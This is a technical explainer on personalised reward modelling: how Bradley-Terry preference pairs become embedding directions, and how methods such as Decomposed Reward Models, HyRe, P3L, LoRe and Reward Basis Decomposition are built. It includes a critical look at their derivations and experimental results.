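# Steering language models along preference dimensions learned from human feedback

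## From comparisons between answers to directions in an embedding space

Chat assistants learn how to answer partly from human comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a language model towards the kind of answer people prefer. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reduces all these choices to a single quality score. That score can rank two answers in only one order, so it can't match both a reader who prefers the warmer answer and one who prefers the shorter.

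Steering along preference dimensions is an attempt to separate those wants. Researchers take the same choices, look for the separate qualities behind them (warmth, rigour, brevity) and treat each quality as a direction in the space of numbers a model uses to represent text. A user can then state how much each quality matters, and the model should answer accordingly. Getting from choices to directions to new text takes several steps, and most studies test only one of them.

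### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference dimensions are learned from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person, or a model standing in for a person, judged better. Pairs are popular because they are easy to collect. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one themselves. However, a pair does not record why one answer was judged better.

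The source of the losing answer also determines which distinctions can be learned from the data. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the data can't show whether people prefer polite answers, however many pairs there are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, lists the same model, an earlier version of it, a deliberately adversarial generator, and human writers as possible sources.

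To get from pairs to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that each item has a positive strength p, and that a judge picks item A over item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as an exponential, p = eʳ, and the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

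Here r is the reward, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95.

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards for answers to different prompts are not comparable either, because all the rewards for one prompt could be shifted by a constant without changing how well they fit the data. The model is also an approximation, since no set of rewards fits someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

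### Why a linear reward is a direction

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to output a reward, r, instead of text. The network turns a prompt and a finished answer into a long list of numbers, called the embedding, which developers usually read off at the last token (word fragment) of the answer. A final linear layer, the reward head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If φ is the embedding and w is the list of weights, the reward is r = w · φ. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, report that the embedding has 2,048 numbers for the small open model Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. A model's embedding space is the space of all its possible embeddings.

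Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · (φ(A) − φ(B))).

When A is the answer that won, the bracket is the pair's difference vector, the winner's embedding minus the loser's. The subtraction cancels everything the two answers share and leaves an arrow from the losing answer to the winning one. The model predicts the choice correctly when, and only when, the angle between this arrow and w is below 90 degrees. In this sense, as Luo and colleagues put it, a human preference is a direction. Doubling the length of w makes the predicted choices more consistent without changing which answer is the favourite.

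Fitting w is ordinary logistic regression on the difference vectors. Each training step computes the probability that the current w assigns to each recorded choice, then moves w along that pair's difference vector in proportion to one minus the probability, so badly predicted pairs have more influence. If w starts at 0, every probability is one half, and the first step is along the average difference vector.

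A preference direction is any vector along which answers become more preferred by some person or group, or according to some criterion. It becomes a preference dimension only when somebody can say what it means, such as "funnier" or "more rigorous". Identifying that meaning takes evidence beyond what this procedure provides.

### Two users and their average

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for warmth and one for brevity. Answer A is (2, 1), rather warm and a bit long. Answer B is (1, 3), cooler and much shorter. The difference A − B is (1, −2). One user cares mostly about warmth, with preference weights w = (1, 0.2), and another cares mostly about brevity, with w = (0.2, 1).

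| Whose weights | w | Reward of A | Reward of B | Difference | P(A preferred to B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth user | (1, 0.2) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Brevity user | (0.2, 1) | 1.4 | 3.2 | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| Average of the two | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.8 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 0.35 |

The averaged reward ranks B first, which suits the brevity user but not the warmth user, who would pick A about two times in three. It also hides their disagreement, since two identical people who each care moderately about both qualities could have the same average weights of (0.6, 0.6). When opposite tastes are about equally strong, the average approaches a tie. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones. A shared reward scores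 the two styles alike and satisfies neither user.

In practice, developers pool the choices and fit one reward to them instead of averaging the weights. The two methods can give different results because the sigmoid is curved. For eight warmth users and three brevity users, the average reward difference is (8 × 0.6 − 3 × 1.8) / 11, or about −0.05, so B is slightly better for the group as a whole. Yet A wins about 50.8% of their votes, because the minority's strong preference counts for less in votes than in reward. A pooled model fitted to this pair would therefore rank A higher. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) builds on this mismatch: one vote from each of many people reveals the average win rate, but the answer that wins more often can have the lower average utility.

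Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooled fitting ranks answers by their Borda count when data is unlimited and pairs are drawn uniformly. The Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is the average probability that an answer beats the others. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced the choices but was not given to the reward model. The clearest example is the identity of the person choosing. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them vote against seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who needed it.

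The obvious remedy is to record who made each choice, but these records contain few choices per person. Aiyer and Shao cite Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. A January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. They also prove that, without any assumption about how users resemble one another, recovering the correct average ranking requires repeated votes by the same user on the same task, and more of them as the gap between the models narrows.

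Personalised reward models get round the shortage by assuming that everyone shares a small set of reward directions and that people differ only in their preference weights. If so, a handful of choices may be enough to estimate a new person's weights. The assumption may be wrong, and the evidence so far is mixed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) cites studies in which personalised methods beat a single shared reward, and another in which the shared reward often did as well or better.

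### Three spaces that are easy to confuse

Papers in this field speak of "directions" and "dimensions" in three different spaces.

| Space | What one point represents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding space of the reward model | A prompt with a finished answer | Thousands of numbers |
| Attribute scores | The same answer, rated on a few named qualities | A handful of numbers |
| Activations of the writing model | The writer's internal state at one layer and one token | Thousands of numbers |

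Attribute scores are a reward model's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), which compares ways to adapt a model to each user's sensitivity to toxic language, describes a user by a profile of six such numbers. If each score comes from its own linear head, any set of weights on the scores corresponds to one direction in the embedding space, the weighted sum of the heads. A direction can't generally be converted back into weights on the scores, because six scores lose most of the information in an embedding of thousands of numbers. Two answers with identical scores may still differ in ways that a reader cares about. Lee and colleagues compute their scores with a small two-layer network on top of the embedding, which is nonlinear, so weights on those scores don't correspond to a single fixed direction.

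The gap between the reward model and the writing model is wider. A reward model reads a finished answer, while the writing model's activations exist only as it produces the answer, token by token. The two are often different networks, with activation vectors of different lengths and no shared meaning for, say, the 300th number. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) had to fit a linear map between models, on neutral text, before a direction from one was useful in another. After the transfer, directions for detecting truthfulness or sentiment kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Directions for changing the output kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by thresholds fixed in advance.

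Even within one network, the best direction for detecting a quality is usually not the best one for producing it. The same two researchers tested a range of directions in three models, from the best statistical detector of a concept to the plain difference between the average activations with and without it. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the plain difference than to the detector. This is because two groups of texts may differ on average along an axis on which the texts within each group also vary widely. A good detector tilts away from that axis to separate the groups cleanly, but steering needs to move activations in the direction in which the groups actually differ.

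The plain difference does not always steer the model as intended either. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the small model Gemma 2-2B about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". The difference between its average activations on the two kinds of question separated them perfectly, but adding that vector while the model wrote made it refuse less and fabricate more. For formatting, a single direction both detected whether the model wrapped its output in code marks and controlled it; steering with it removed the marks from every answer. Galeone and colleagues also found that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling direction does not predict whether detection and control will coincide, so one has to test the vector by adding it.

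The loss can be partly repaired. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that detectors restricted to directions with a large effect on the model's later computation steered much better than ordinary ones, while their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. None of these experiments used a reward head fitted to human preference pairs, so they apply to preference directions only by analogy. But a reward head is a detector by construction, so I would expect the same problem with any vector trained only to tell preferred answers from rejected ones.

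### Four ways to act on a preference

Conditioning a model means making its output depend on a preference that somebody supplies at the time of use. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of methods for generating text, separates control by training from control at the moment of writing. Four routes recur:

- Choosing among sampled answers. The model writes several answers, the reward model scores each one with the user's weights, and the user receives the top one ("best-of-N"). This needs no training of the writer, but it multiplies the cost of every reply and cannot deliver an answer that the model never samples.
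- Training a policy, the technical name for the model that writes, to earn a high reward along the chosen direction. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The result is fast to use, but a new direction means a new training run unless the policy also learned to take the direction as an input.
- Putting the preference in the prompt, as words or as numbers. One method in *Beyond a Global Norm* rewrites the user's question according to the six-number profile before the model sees it.
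- Adding a vector to the activations. Activation steering, in the definition of *FleetPilot* (2026), changes a model's intermediate representations and leaves its parameters alone; the added vector is the steering vector.

A reward direction can be used directly in best-of-N sampling or training, where it scores finished answers, as it was fitted to do. A prompt must express the preference in a form that the generating model can interpret. Activation steering needs a vector from the generating model's own activations, so a reward head from another network will not work.

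### Five senses of "generalises"

The weakest claim about a direction is that it predicts preferences on new prompts. Researchers usually test this with held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs not used in fitting for which the model correctly predicts the preferred answer. If these pairs come from the same people and the same kinds of question as the data used for fitting, high accuracy supports only this claim. Held-out accuracy also doesn't measure the quality of the text that a steered model writes.

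It is harder to make this work for new users. Lee and colleagues report accuracy separately for people whose choices were in the training data and for people whose choices were not. For a new user, they keep the shared reward functions fixed and infer only the weights from a small set of that person's choices. Such sets are normally small. Users in PRISM, a public dataset that records who made each choice, have 5.7 conversations on average. How well this can work depends on who was in the training data. Kang proves that learning is efficient only if the users' weights, taken together, cover every direction that could change which answer is best. If nobody in the data minded long answers, training would not push the shared functions to include brevity, and a new user who does mind could not add it, because their choices affect only the weights.

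A direction learned on one task may also not carry over to another, such as from chat to fiction or from travel advice to code. For example, warmth in a condolence letter and warmth in a bug report may not lie along the same direction. Tests often can't show whether a direction carries over because they use data from the same source as the fitting. Sadeghi and Becker concede this limitation for truthfulness. They computed and evaluated their directions on the same question set, so a gain might come from the concept or just from matching the test.

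A requested direction can also lie outside the training range. Suppose every user in the data had weights between (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), and somebody now asks for warm and long answers, w = (1, −1). The formula still gives answer A a probability of 0.95, but the data contain no choices that test this prediction. Some systems exclude such requests by design. In Lee and colleagues' model, the weights are never negative and always sum to one, so a dislike of brevity would need a separate reward function.

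Finally, several dimensions can be used at once. Adding their rewards is easy, but writing a text with a high total is harder, because warmth tends to take words and brevity removes them. The scores also have to be on sensible scales. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is true for picking the best answer by a single reward, but not by a weighted sum. If the brevity scores of A and B shrink from 1 and 3 to 1 and 1.1, B still ranks as the briefer answer, but A now has the higher total for the brevity user, 1.4 to 1.3.

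## Decomposed Reward Models: principal components of preference data

Personalised reward models need a set of directions that all users share. Luo and colleagues extract such a set from ordinary preference pairs, with no record of who made each choice or why. Their Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs), published in July 2025, replace the single reward head with 100 heads, then use 5 to 15 of a new user's choices to weight those heads for that user. Each head is a direction along which preferred and rejected answers differ widely, and the method trains none of them.

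### From 550,000 pairs to 100 reward heads

Luo and colleagues used a public collection of about 550,000 preference pairs. People judged some of the pairs and GPT models judged others, so "human preference" describes the collection only loosely. A model with fixed parameters turns each pair into a difference vector, z = φ(winner) − φ(loser). For this step, they mostly used two open reward models, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM.

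They then run principal component analysis (PCA) on the difference vectors. PCA summarises a cloud of points by a few directions. The standard method, described in *Two derivations of Principal Component Analysis on datasets of distributions* (2023), first centres the points by subtracting their average from each one. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred points have the most variance. The second has the most variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The components are the eigenvectors wᵢ of the covariance matrix Σ, so Σwᵢ = sᵢwᵢ, where sᵢ is the variance along wᵢ. There are as many components as numbers in the embedding, and the experiments use the 50 with the most variance.

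PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component. If w is a component, so is −w, because the data has the same variance along both. As reward heads, however, w and −w rank every pair in opposite orders. *EasySteer* (2025), a toolkit for activation steering, chooses the sign by projecting positive and negative examples onto the component and flipping it if the negatives score higher on average. This works when everyone agrees which examples are positive. Applied to preference data, it would choose the sign that matches the majority's preference, but someone with the opposite preference needs the reversed direction.

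Luo and colleagues therefore keep both signs of each component, which turns 50 components into 100 heads. This also compensates for their weighting rule, which allows only positive weights. Positive weights on v and −v give the same set of rewards as one weight of either sign on v, as Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*.

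### Weighting the heads for one user

The weighting rule is called Hypothesis Reweighting, or HyRe. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* for a different set of heads, which they trained together on one shared network. In the DRM version, each head i first receives a loss, averaged over the new user's pairs:

Lᵢ = average of −log σ(wᵢ · z)

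The loss is small when the head puts the user's winners well above the losers. A softmax turns the losses into positive weights that add up to one, and the weighted sum of the heads is the user's reward direction:

kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ), w_user = Σᵢ kᵢwᵢ

This takes no training, only the embeddings of a few pairs and some arithmetic.

In the original rule, Lee, Williams and colleagues count a head's mistakes instead of using the logarithmic loss, because one mislabelled pair can make that loss huge and eliminate a good head. In one of their tests, on requests that a model should decline, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with mistake counts but only to 62.3% with logarithmic loss. DRMs use the logarithmic loss but rescale the features so that no single pair dominates.

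The original also sums the losses, so its weights concentrate more on the best heads with every example. With averaging, supplying 15 choices instead of 5 makes a user's weights more reliable without concentrating them further.

Keeping both signs has a further consequence, which neither paper works out. Since log σ(x) − log σ(−x) = x, the weights of a head and its negative always have the ratio

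k₊ / k₋ = exp(w · z̄),

where z̄ is the average of the user's (rescaled) difference vectors. Before the user has made any choices, all the weights are equal, each head cancels its negative, and every answer gets a reward of zero. A DRM thus has no default taste to fall back on. When the projections w · z̄ are small, the net weight of a component is about (w · z̄)/100. The user's reward direction is then just z̄, scaled down, with everything outside the 50 components removed.

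On this reading, PCA filters noise from a handful of choices. Luo and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which would be to use z̄ itself as the reward direction, without PCA.

### The derivation and its sign error

The paper also offers a mathematical reason for choosing PCA. It starts from the usual fit of a single reward vector w, with a penalty λ on its length:

J(w) = E[log σ(w · z)] − λ‖w‖²

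Here E is the average over all pairs. The gradient of J is

E[(1 − σ(w · z)) z] − 2λw.

Luo and colleagues assume that the difference vectors are centred, so that E[z] = 0, and that w · z is small. They replace 1 − σ(x) with ½ + cx, where c is an unspecified constant. The ½ term drops out because of the centring, and setting the gradient to zero leaves cΣw = 2λw. This makes w an eigenvector of Σ, and so a principal component. Luo and colleagues describe the link as approximate and say that the two methods are not equivalent.

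The trouble is the constant. Working it out, which the paper does not do, undoes the result. The sigmoid rises through ½ with a slope of ¼, so 1 − σ(x) ≈ ½ − x/4 and c = −¼. The condition becomes

Σw = −8λw.

A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues because a variance can't be negative. The only solution is therefore w = 0, which doesn't define a direction.

A better approximation wouldn't help, because log σ is concave. By Jensen's inequality, E[log σ(w · z)] can't exceed log σ(w · E[z]), which equals log ½ for centred data, so no direction fits centred difference vectors better than chance by this measure. If the length of w is fixed at one, as in an earlier step of the paper, every component is a stationary point of the approximate objective, but the component with the least variance is the best.

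Centring is what loses the preference. If μ is the average difference vector and the data are left uncentred, the same approximation gives

w ≈ 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ,

with Σ now the uncentred average of zzᵀ and I the identity matrix. The fitted reward starts from μ, the average step from loser to winner, and shrinks it most along the directions with the largest spread. Those are the directions that PCA tends to rank first.

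Suppose winning responses are warmer than losing ones by one unit on average, with a standard deviation of one. Their lengths differ by about three units, but in either direction, so the average difference is zero. Length is then the first principal component, even though it predicts the winner no better than chance. Warmth alone picks the winner in 84% of pairs if the warmth differences are normally distributed.

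The recorded choices hardly affect the components. Swapping the winner and loser changes z to −z, which leaves the product zzᵀ unchanged. Centring subtracts μμᵀ from the average of these products, an identity that *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) writes out, so the choices affect the components only through μμᵀ. Without centring, randomly reassigning the winners in all 550,000 pairs would give the same components. PCA therefore finds the ways in which paired answers differ, whether or not those differences matter to people.

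An informal argument still supports using PCA. If half of the users want longer answers and half want shorter ones, length cancels out of the mean μ but remains in the variance, so PCA can pick up a quality that people disagree about. The first component also performs about as well as a trained head on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It scores 0.735 with Gemma, against 0.733 for the trained head, and 0.869 with Llama, against 0.862.

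*PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) shows that centring leaves the first component unchanged if the first centred component is parallel to the mean. This may well be the case here, because both networks had already had reward training, which could have made overall quality the direction of greatest variance in their embeddings. But this is a guess about two particular networks, so the evidence for DRMs has to come from the experiments.

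### Accuracy against trained heads and random heads

The test closest to personalisation uses the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) data from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo generated more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer depends on a stated criterion. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours the essay that uses verified nutritional and historical facts, and another favours the essay that addresses the economics of the food industry.

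Luo and colleagues treated each of five kinds of criterion (user-friendliness, narrative quality, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour) as a user. These users are more consistent than people. Pitis and colleagues also avoided ambiguous examples, which made the right answer rather easy to find once the criterion is known. Eldagla and colleagues used real people's choices from PRISM and Community Alignment, and found no reliable gain from fitting a direction to each user.

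The table shows the share of pairs each method ranked correctly. Every method except the single head used HyRe to set its weights, with 5 labelled pairs per category on RPR and 15 on RewardBench.

| Test and embedding model | One trained head | Trained ensemble | Random heads, uniform | Random heads, Gaussian | PCA heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, Gemma-2B | 0.714 | 0.721 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
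| RPR, Llama3-8B | 0.844 | 0.832 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| RewardBench, Llama3-8B | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |

The single head is a weak baseline because it uses no pairs from the category on which it is tested. The random heads are a more informative control because they use the same embeddings, weighting rule and labelled pairs as the principal-component heads, and differ only in having arbitrary directions.

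On RPR with Gemma, the PCA heads gain 0.186 over the single head. Uniformly drawn random heads gain 0.134, or 72% of that, so most of the improvement comes from having many heads and a few labelled examples. Gaussian random heads account for only 31%. With Llama, the PCA heads gain 0.087. Gaussian heads account for 36% of that, and uniform heads do worse than the single head. On RewardBench, random heads account for two thirds of the gain with Gemma and none of it with Llama, but the Llama gain is only 0.014, barely more than the standard deviation of 0.012 between adaptation sets.

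The PCA heads beat both kinds of random head in every row, so the choice of directions matters. It is hard to say how much, because the random control looks unstable. Each random head has thousands of entries, so heads drawn from a Gaussian and from a uniform distribution centred on zero should perform almost identically once scaled to equal length. Yet the two differ by 0.077 on RPR with Gemma. Either the uniform distribution was not centred on zero or the scores depend heavily on a single draw. The reported standard deviations are across 20 different sets of labelled pairs, and the paper does not mention redrawing the heads.

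The trained ensemble, which follows the original HyRe design, scores almost the same as one head, and its score is identical to three decimals across adaptation sets. Its heads had evidently learned nearly the same ranking, so reweighting them made little difference. Lee, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees diversity among trained heads. In their own experiments, reweighting did modestly help a 2B ensemble, which reached 89.7% on RewardBench with ten examples per category, against 88.4% for the reward model they started from.

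Luo and colleagues also tried gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model without reward training, as the source of embeddings. The PCA heads scored 0.830 on RewardBench and 0.796 on RPR, against 0.759 and 0.746 for a single trained head. The paper reports these improvements over the single head as 7.8% and 26%, but in its own table those percentages match only the improvements over the random heads, which scored 0.770 and 0.630. The margins over the single head are 7.1 and 5.0 percentage points.

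Accuracy on RewardBench improves with more labelled pairs and more heads, but levels off after about 15 pairs and at around 100 heads. With only three pairs, the results are erratic and fewer heads can do better, probably because so few pairs often lead to weighting the wrong heads.

### What a single head means

Luo and colleagues also test the heads one at a time and report the best of the top 100 for each quality. With Gemma, head 9 ranks 96.4% of the humour pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for the trained head. They take this as evidence that the heads are interpretable.

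Choosing the best head on the test data inflates its score. Each category has over 80 pairs, according to the paper, and the humour scores are consistent with a set of 84. On 84 pairs, the accuracy of a head that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.055. The best of 100 such heads, guessing independently, would be expected to reach about 0.64, so selection by luck can't explain a score of 0.964.

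Guessing is too low a baseline, however, because all 84 pairs reward the same quality. The winners therefore differ from the losers in similar ways, and an arbitrary direction may be right or wrong on most pairs. The method keeps both signs of each direction, so even a direction that is usually wrong yields a head that is usually right. The fair comparison is the best of 100 random heads on the same pairs, which the paper does not report.

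Even if a head predicts humour, it may be measuring something else. Head 9 also ties for the best score on user-friendliness, and head 12 leads on both narrative and linguistic creativity. Perhaps head 9 measures a light conversational tone that helps with both humour and user-friendliness. The researchers say they did not examine what each head captures, so by the definition used here the heads are preference directions and not yet preference dimensions. Giving directions names that a user could edit is a separate problem.

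The paper compares the weights that HyRe assigns to different test categories. The weights for storytelling correlate at about 0.87 with those for humour and with those for creativity, and at −0.35 with those for scientific rigour. These correlations summarise the test sets, but they don't show whether a writer must give up rigour to tell a better story.

Luo and colleagues tested DRM only on ranking finished answers and did not train a policy. The closest evidence about output comes from Lee, Williams and colleagues, who used their reweighted ensemble to choose among existing machine-written summaries. After 16 examples, the chosen summaries won 63.5% of comparisons, against 61.4% with equal weights and 50% for a random choice.

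### P3L: training policies on the directions

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller et al., October 2026) presents Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), which applies the DRM method to the movement of simulated robots. Instead of two answers, a judge compares two trajectories, which are the recorded states and actions of a car, arm or humanoid. P3L runs PCA on the differences to find the directions, keeps both signs of each, and uses HyRe to weight them for a new user. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to earn a high reward along that user's direction.

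The group had no large pretrained model to supply embeddings, so it trained two versions of its own encoder. The anonymous version learns to recognise a trajectory when different parts of it are hidden, without using information about who chose what. The identity-aware version also uses the identity of the user who made each choice, and places trajectories that the same user preferred close together. Because PCA on difference vectors takes so little from the choices themselves, the anonymous version must learn a new user's preferences almost entirely from that user's answers.

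The hardest setting is a simulated kitchen where each user wants the robot to do one task, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. The comparison method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), infers a hidden variable for each user and needs to know which user made each choice.

| Possible tasks | Choices predicted: VPL | Identity-aware P3L | Anonymous P3L | Tasks completed: VPL | Identity-aware P3L | Anonymous P3L |
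|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4% | 100.0% | 90.4% | 36.3% | 83.4% | 33.4% |
| 3 | 51.4% | 84.1% | 82.7% | 13.4% | 79.9% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% | 10.3% | 66.1% | 4.6% |

With three tasks, the two versions of P3L predict choices almost equally well, but one completes more than three times as many tasks as the other. For the user who wanted the light switched on, the anonymous version predicted 84% of choices correctly, but its policy never flipped the switch. A reward can rank recorded attempts well and still fail to train a policy that reaches the goal, perhaps because the policy finds other behaviour that scores just as highly. The same could happen with DRMs in language, where researchers have measured only accuracy on pairs.

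Kalra and colleagues used only the two simplest environments to test new users whose goals were absent from the training data. They left out one simulated user at a time, then gave the system 30 choices from that user. In a reaching task with four possible goals, identity-aware P3L predicted every test choice correctly, and its policies earned 32.6 points on average, about as many as for familiar users. The anonymous version predicted 94.3% of choices and averaged 22.7 points, while VPL predicted 42.3% and averaged 19.6 points.

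The layout of the task may partly explain this success. Some of the goals lie opposite each other, and P3L used only two components here. A goal that nobody in the training data wanted can therefore be the negative of one that somebody did want, and keeping both signs of each component covers it. Kang's condition that the users in the training data must together cover every direction that matters would then hold even if none of them wanted one of the goals.

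Results on the driving task were more mixed. For an unseen user who wanted to drive in the right-hand lane, both versions of P3L scored 29.8 and VPL scored 0.7. For one who wanted speed, all three methods scored between 5 and 6. For one who wanted above all to avoid collisions, all three did badly, with scores from −13.6 to −22.1. Almost all of identity-aware P3L's average advantage comes from the user who preferred the right-hand lane. The accuracy figures for unseen users are also based on only 15 test choices per user in the reaching task and 10 in the driving task.

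Several features of these experiments have no counterpart in language. Each simulated user has one fixed objective, while a reader may want rigour in one answer and brevity in the next. The simulator can check whether the kettle moved, but no such check exists for whether a reply is warm. The researchers also set the number of components by hand, after trial runs, to between two and ten. In most environments it matched or came close to the number of objectives, which nobody knows for text.

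P3L's data and compute requirements are a further obstacle. It asked its users for 180 choices in the four-task kitchen and 250 for the humanoid, far more than the 5 to 15 that DRMs need for ranking. It also trains a separate policy for every user, which is feasible in these small simulations but would take a lot of compute for a chat assistant.

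## Per-user weights on shared directions: LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition

Decomposed Reward Models take their directions from how paired answers differ and use almost no information about who preferred what. If a dataset records who made each choice, researchers can instead fit the directions and everyone's weights together. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this with Low-Rank Reward Modeling. Eldagla and colleagues then built Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), which splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part, so that they could measure what the personal part adds. They could not detect any contribution from it on PRISM and Community Alignment.

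### Fitting directions and weights together

LoRe's central idea comes from recommender systems. A film recommender, for example, might have a table with one row per viewer and one column per film, but most of the ratings are missing. If taste in films depends on a few underlying qualities, the full table has low rank, which means that multiplying a small table of viewers' weights by a small table of films' qualities reproduces it, including the missing ratings.

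Nobody can list every answer to every prompt as one lists films, so Bose and colleagues replace the table of qualities with functions that score any text. In their experiments, these functions are linear in the embedding of a reward model whose parameters stay fixed. The reward for user u is then

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x, y) is the embedding of prompt x with answer y, the columns of the matrix V are K basis directions, and w_u contains the user's K weights. The product V w_u is the user's preference direction. If K is 8, we need to estimate only 8 numbers from a new user's choices instead of 4,096.

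Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over V and all the users' weights at once. LoRe averages the loss within each user first, so someone with 200 choices counts no more than someone with four. For a new user, V stays fixed and only the weights are trained. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* describes a method of the same form that infers a user's weights from about ten responses.

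### Opposite tastes on a single direction

LoRe's weights must be non-negative and add up to one. If there is only one basis direction v, its weight is always 1, so every user gets the same reward. If v points towards warmth, a user who dislikes warm answers needs −v, which would require a negative weight.

A second column equal to −v solves the problem, as it does for DRMs. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) then give 0.8v, and weights of (0.1, 0.9) give −0.8v. More generally, the directions available to users fill the shape whose corners are the columns of V, and two opposite directions are both available only if that shape contains the origin. In a plane, three columns at 120 degrees to each other are enough to surround the origin and make every direction available. For m independent qualities, m + 1 columns are needed. The constraint therefore requires one extra column, which matters a lot for a model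 with one column but hardly at all for a model with ten.

Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this with simulated users. With one column, LoRe predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, no better than chance, while RBD, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%. With two columns, LoRe reached 88.8%.

### Splitting the weights into shared and personal parts

RBD writes each user's weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u. The first term is the same for everybody, and the second belongs to one user. Both can have either sign. The vector V w̄ is the population direction, and V(w̄ + δ_u) is the direction for user u. If z is a pair's difference vector, the method minimises

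average of −log σ(z · V(w̄ + δ_u)) + λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ · (average over users of ‖V δ_u‖²)

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, this time averaged over all pairs, so each user counts in proportion to the number of choices they made. The two penalties, whose strengths can be set separately, keep the shared direction and the personal deviations short. Once the model is fitted, setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward for everyone, and any drop in accuracy shows how much personalisation helped.

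The penalties alone determine how the users' directions are split between the shared population direction w̄ and the individual deviations δ_u, because adding a vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u changes no prediction. With the users' directions held fixed, minimising the two penalties makes w̄ equal to the users' average direction multiplied by λ_δ / (λ_pop + λ_δ). Eldagla and colleagues settled on λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10, which makes this factor 0.999, so their population direction is effectively the plain average of the users' directions.

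### Why a single column has no fixed meaning

In RBD, a column of V can't be interpreted as a trait such as "warmth", because the columns are not identifiable, meaning that different sets of columns fit the data equally well. For any invertible K × K matrix R, replacing V with VR and every list of weights w with R⁻¹w leaves every prediction unchanged, since VR · R⁻¹w = Vw. The penalties also stay the same, because they depend on V and the weights only through the products Vw.

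How we interpret the two users from the earlier example depends on the basis. One basis has columns for warmth and brevity. The other keeps the warmth column but replaces the brevity column with the sum of the two.

| | Weights on warmth; brevity | Weights on warmth; warmth plus brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth user | 1; 0.2 | 0.8; 0.2 |
| Brevity user | 0.2; 1 | −0.8; 1 |

Both bases give each user the same rewards, but the second makes the brevity user seem to dislike warmth, which this user mildly likes. A slider attached to a column would have the same problem, because its effect would depend on which of the equivalent bases training happened to reach.

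Eldagla and colleagues therefore report only the population direction and the users' directions, which are the same in every basis. When they need separate axes, they run PCA on the personal deviations V δ_u and rotate the result so that each axis is as simple as possible. LoRe's constraint removes only some of the freedom in choosing a basis. Any set of columns whose corners enclose all the users' directions fits the choices equally well, so the columns are determined only if some users are near the corners.

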